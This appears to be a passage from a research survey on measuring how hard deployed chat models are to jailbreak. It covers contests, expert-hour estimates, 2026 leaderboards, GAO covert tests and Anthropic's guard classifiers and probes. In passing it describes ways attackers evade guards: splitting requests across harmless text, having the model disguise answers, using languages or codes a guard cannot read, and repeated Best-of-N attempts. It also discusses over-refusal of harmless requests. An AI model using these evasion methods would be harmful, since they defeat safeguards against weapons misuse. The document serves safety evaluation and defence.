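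About 90% of the practice prompts in HackAPrompt went to ChatGPT and FlanT5-XXL, although the organisers had expected participants to attack GPT-3 most because it was the default model and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. The organisers gave double points for beating ChatGPT and a separate cash prize for beating FlanT5-XXL. The scoring also penalised long prompts, so winning entries are a poor guide to what an attacker would do without that penalty.

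Real attackers have different incentives from contest participants. Someone who wants help with one dangerous project can spend weeks on it and doesn't need to break 240 requests in 30 minutes each. They may also know the subject well enough to ask better questions than a volunteer. But a provider can suspend a real attacker's account, and contest participants often get more information than an outsider. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the agent's earlier conversation and the exact action to trigger, but didn't let them send a second message after the agent responded. The contest's success rates could therefore overstate or understate how often real attacks succeed.

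Contests are harder to interpret when no attacker succeeds. No one solved HackAPrompt's tenth challenge, which allowed only emojis, and the organisers don't know whether a solution exists. A company that offers a bounty, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers, faces the same uncertainty if nobody claims it.

### AI systems as conversational attackers

Language models can also invent pretexts, respond to refusals and spread a request over several messages. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) argues that they can. Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment is not evidence against this claim, because it included no automated attack that used conversation. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses conversation, because its code was not yet public.

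Results from 2026 suggest that AI attackers have improved a lot. Teams of agents used by Kurakin and colleagues had far more success against Gemini 4 Argon than old contest attacks had against recent Gemini models. But this compares new attacks by AI with reused attacks by people, who might also have done well if they had attacked Gemini 4 Argon directly.

AI companies still pay people to attack their models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six runs of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections that Reflection, Beam's developer, is sponsoring with other AI companies. The companies would have less reason to pay if their own AI attackers found everything that people find, although contests also supply training material.

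Human attacks are expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a test of a prompt-injection defence, seven experts worked for 144 hours and cost about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model, so each success cost about $50. Even if people remain the better attackers, a developer with a limited budget may find more weaknesses with AI.

None of these experiments gave people and the AI agents of 2026 the same targets and budget, so it remains unclear whether the gap has closed. A fair comparison should also record which attacks each side found. If people and agents each kept finding attacks that the other had missed, many more would probably remain undiscovered. Finding mostly the same attacks would be more reassuring, but both sides could still overlook the same weaknesses, since much of what language models learn about jailbreaks comes from text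 that people wrote.

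## Measurements of deployed chat systems

A company that sells access to a chat model can add safeguards, monitor users, and change the model or its safeguards at any time. To measure how much this helps, testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed harmful answers to most requests in a field such as biological weapons. Someone planning an attack would need many answers, so a universal jailbreak is a better sign of danger than a single harmful reply.

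### Expert hours per jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks leading models, often in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. The work required differed greatly between two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a method that succeeded on 98% of requests about biological misuse with the first model, and more than seven hours to find one that succeeded on 89% with the second.

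This fortyfold rise comes from a single pair of models, and the expert attacked the first with a method that was already public but had to invent one for the second. Inventing a new attack on the first model might also have taken longer than 10 minutes, so part of the rise may only show that the second developer had blocked the known attacks.

The Institute's testers sometimes have access that criminals don't have. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models, and that Anthropic shared its classifiers. If the seven-hour test involved such access, an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

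Xander Davies, whose team at the Institute does this work, calls hours a "pretty rough metric". *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) breaks the figures down by type of harm, provider and access to the weights.

| What differs | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm, same model | Other harmful requests: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours |
| Provider, same type of harm | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
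| Access to the model | Open weights: 20 minutes | Well-defended closed model: 5 hours |

These gaps help explain why a company can publish strong test results for a new model while people online post jailbreaks of it within days. The results and the jailbreaks may both be genuine, because the company has concentrated its defences on a few kinds of harm. Protection is uneven even within one kind, and the Institute's testers found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

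Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences, and only slightly to smarter models. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected in the 2025 agent contest. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Howe and colleagues had found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted attacks better, but those models all came from one developer. Between developers, differences in safety work probably outweigh the effect of size. The contest attacks targeted agents, so the correlation might be different for requests about weapons.

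A more capable model can even be easier to attack. The Institute gives the example of an attacker who writes to the model in a language or code that a weaker guard can't read. Misspellings may similarly produce text that the chat model understands but the guard doesn't.

### The 2026 leaderboards

In July 2026 FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaking deployed models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. The researchers sent the attacks to each model through its provider's ordinary API, so the provider's own guards could also block them.

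The 360 test requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried every attack on eight requests per field. They retested the promising attacks on 24 others, then ran those that still worked well on all 72 requests in the field. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

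| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

About one random attack in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, so an attacker with this toolkit would soon find one. For the two models where no universal attack was found, the results give only a statistical lower bound on the effort needed to find one. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the share of attacks in the pool that would work is probably below 0.3% and could be zero.

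Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target, because running such a search for every attack and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The leaderboard is therefore a very large static test. Several research defences passed static tests before Nasr and colleagues broke them with adaptive attacks. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

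The automated judge probably made the models look safer than they were. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those error rates applied uniformly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to get a measured success rate of 75%. Attacks that worked on 80% or 90% of requests may therefore have gone uncounted, perhaps on the two strongest models as well.

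Gray Swan instead tracks the chance that a model breaks within one attempt. Its researchers use single-message and longer attacks on 54 models and keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in 1.4% of attempts involving chemical weapons and 2.9% of those involving biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. We can infer little from these per-attempt rates about what a patient attacker could achieve with a thousand attempts.

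Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines four public tests with a new one based on common jailbreak techniques. Because a model that refused everything would top a ranking based on refusals alone, the index averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving refusals more weight. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks. It tested closed models through the developers' own services but ran open models locally without safety classifiers, as an attacker could.

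The way a test scores blocked prompts can also favour some providers. One of the index's public tests is based on FORTRESS. On Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard, a harmful prompt gets a harm score of zero if the provider's filter blocks it, but a blocked harmless prompt does not count as a refusal. A provider could therefore improve its score with a filter that also blocks many harmless prompts. Artificial Analysis uses its own version of the test, which may score blocked prompts differently.

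The most realistic of the recent tests came from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Each service helped produce a feasible plan for a physical attack in less than 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

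| Test | What it counts | Budget | Access | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Until an attack worked | Sometimes privileged | Few models and testers |
| Timm and colleagues | Universal jailbreaks, and the cost of finding one | 1,500 fixed attacks | Ordinary programming interface | Attacks that adapt to the target |
| Gray Swan | Breaks per attempt | One attempt | Messages only | Persistent attackers |
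| Artificial Analysis | Refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | Fixed requests | Developers' services, or local copies of open models | Sophisticated attacks |
| GAO | Whether a service helps produce a feasible attack plan | Under 12 hours | Covert use of public services | One plan per service |

These results can't be converted to a single scale. With the 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra on biological weapons, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after 24 attempts if attempts were independent. Those attempts might take only a few minutes, but that break might answer only one request, while the Institute measures the time it takes to find a method that works on nearly all requests. The Best-of-N results also showed that attempts aren't independent.

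The units of measurement are also inconsistent. Adding a thousand weak attacks to a test would lower the success rate per attempt without making any model safer. A dollar figure changes with the price of sending prompts, and what an expert can do in an hour depends on the expert, including what they learned from breaking earlier models. Comparisons between models within one test are more reliable, because most of these distortions affect all the models alike.

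The same differences can explain why some results seem to conflict. Claude helped GAO's investigators in the spring, yet two Claude models resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks that summer. GAO needed a single plan, which its investigators built over hours from existing information. FAR.AI looked for a reusable method that worked on dozens of requests, many of them highly technical, with one message and at most a fixed follow-up.

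### Guard classifiers trained from written rules

FAR.AI's researchers credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. The best documented of these is Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained guard classifiers from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. They trained the guards in four steps:

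1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The researchers add harmless requests and answers so that the guards don't learn to block everything that sounds scientific.
4. They train one language model to screen the user's message and another to screen the answer.

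The second guard has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. It therefore learns to predict, from the first few tokens, whether the whole answer will be harmful. If y is the label of the full answer and T its length in tokens, training minimises

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over k from 1 to T of error(y, prediction from the first k tokens)

The next-token loss keeps the model close to ordinary language modelling, and λ sets the loss's weight. The service cuts the answer off when the prediction passes a threshold.

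Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. None of them got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the guard had flagged an answer.

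The prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built a milder version, which raised refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. With this version, the system refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The bounty result comes from the prototype, but people often quote it with the milder version's refusal and cost figures as if they described the same classifiers.

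Attackers did find universal jailbreaks after more attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses they found in the first generation of the system. Some attackers got past the guard on the input by scattering the pieces of a request through harmless material. Others had the model disguise its answer, which got past the guard on the output because it checked the answer without the question that would have revealed the disguise. Two of these attacks also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2%, one to 49% and the other to 32.3%.

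Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate guards with an exchange classifier, which judges the question and answer together. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a small classifier in front of it, which passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chat model's internal activations.

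The probe gives each token t the score

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, and W and b come from training. During training, the scores are averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. The probe adds almost no cost because the chat model has already computed the activations. On one open model, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

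Training needs some care, because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z_s / τ) over all tokens s)

With τ = 1, a token that scores −4 gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that scores 3. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without a penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

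If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges in Anthropic's traffic to the classifier.

| System | High-risk breaks found | Breaks that answered all eight test questions | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
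|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A break counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk break took 30 hours to find.

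The reduction in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the evidence on robustness is weaker than the rates suggest. At the first system's rate, the final system's 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Its single break therefore doesn't prove that it is stronger than the first. Together, the three newer systems had eight breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate, which is better evidence for the exchange classifier. That comparison is still imperfect because the questions and prizes changed between tests.

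Cunningham and colleagues also qualify the zeros in a footnote. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the like-for-like figure for the older design is 0.073%. Both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. One refusal in 2,000 requests is a modest burden for most users, although it may fall mainly on chemists and biologists. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

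### Responding after an attack works

The text classifiers of the 2010s were mostly fixed files on a researcher's computer, so a misspelling that fooled one would always fool it. Developers can update a hosted service after someone finds an attack. Davies's team reports the attacks it finds to OpenAI and Anthropic and works with them on fixes. The Institute lists faster repair of universal jailbreaks among the reasons that safeguards have improved. With Constitutional Classifiers, the developer can write a new rule or generate examples of a new attack, then retrain the guard without retraining the chat model.

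Fixing a jailbreak quickly increases the attacker's search time per use, even if finding a jailbreak takes as long as before. If a jailbreak takes F hours to find and works n times before the provider blocks it, the attacker spends F/n hours searching per use. For a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find, this is about four minutes per use if it works 100 times, but 84 minutes if the provider blocks it after five uses. A quick fix helps least against someone who needs only a few answers and gets them all on the first day, because they keep those answers after the jailbreak is blocked.

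Providers can also suspend accounts, a defense that wasn't available for a classifier running on a laptop. Bans hinder Best-of-N attacks more than a jailbreak attempted through careful conversation. GAO's investigators triggered suspensions but still got their plans. An attacker banned by one company can also switch to another.

Providers receive many jailbreak reports and have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a scheme for rating how severe a jailbreak is. A shared scale would be useful because testers currently set different thresholds. Timm and colleagues require success on 75% of the requests in a field, Cunningham and colleagues require six questions out of eight for a high-risk break, and GAO required only a single plan. A method that takes 100 hours to find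 but then works for anyone who copies it may deserve a more urgent fix than one that takes ten minutes and yields only insults, although ranking by time to jailbreak alone would reverse that order.

### Which side moves second

In the retests of research defences, the attacker always worked against a defence that no longer changed. The provider of a hosted service, however, can respond to every attack it learns about, and attackers then have to work out what changed.

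The provider also sees more of each exchange than the attacker does, because it logs the full text of an attack while the attacker may learn only that something blocked the message. But a jailbreak that no guard detects is hard to find among millions of conversations, and a criminal has no reason to report it. Providers can pay bounties to people who are willing to disclose such jailbreaks.

Fixes tend to be narrow. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they expressed the underlying ideas in new words, and hundreds of the resulting attacks worked. Ten of their expert-chosen attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one. Belinkov and Bisk had found much the same in machine translation, where training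 on keyboard typos barely helped with people's natural mistakes.

Attackers have improved too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Two months earlier, Davies had predicted that attacks would keep getting more sophisticated wherever determined people work on them, and said the field was "a long way from cracking it". Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade, has become more hopeful. He was fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to the introduction to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* The two views are compatible, because a defence that determined experts can always break may still stop most people who would misuse a model. Raising the time needed from minutes to hours matters most for those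 with the least skill and patience.

None of this helps once a developer has released a model's weights, because the developer no longer controls the copies people run. FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their leaderboard. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst when tested as autonomous agents.

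A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This protection can remain in place when the model's weights are shared. The Institute describes early evidence that the method works without much damage to harmless abilities, but considers it unclear how precise or effective it can be in practice.

The Institute sees guards on closed systems mainly as a way to gain time. Building a model with a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so an ability that first appears behind strong guards will eventually appear without them. Governments and companies can use the time in between to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model could help someone attack. The Institute cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025.
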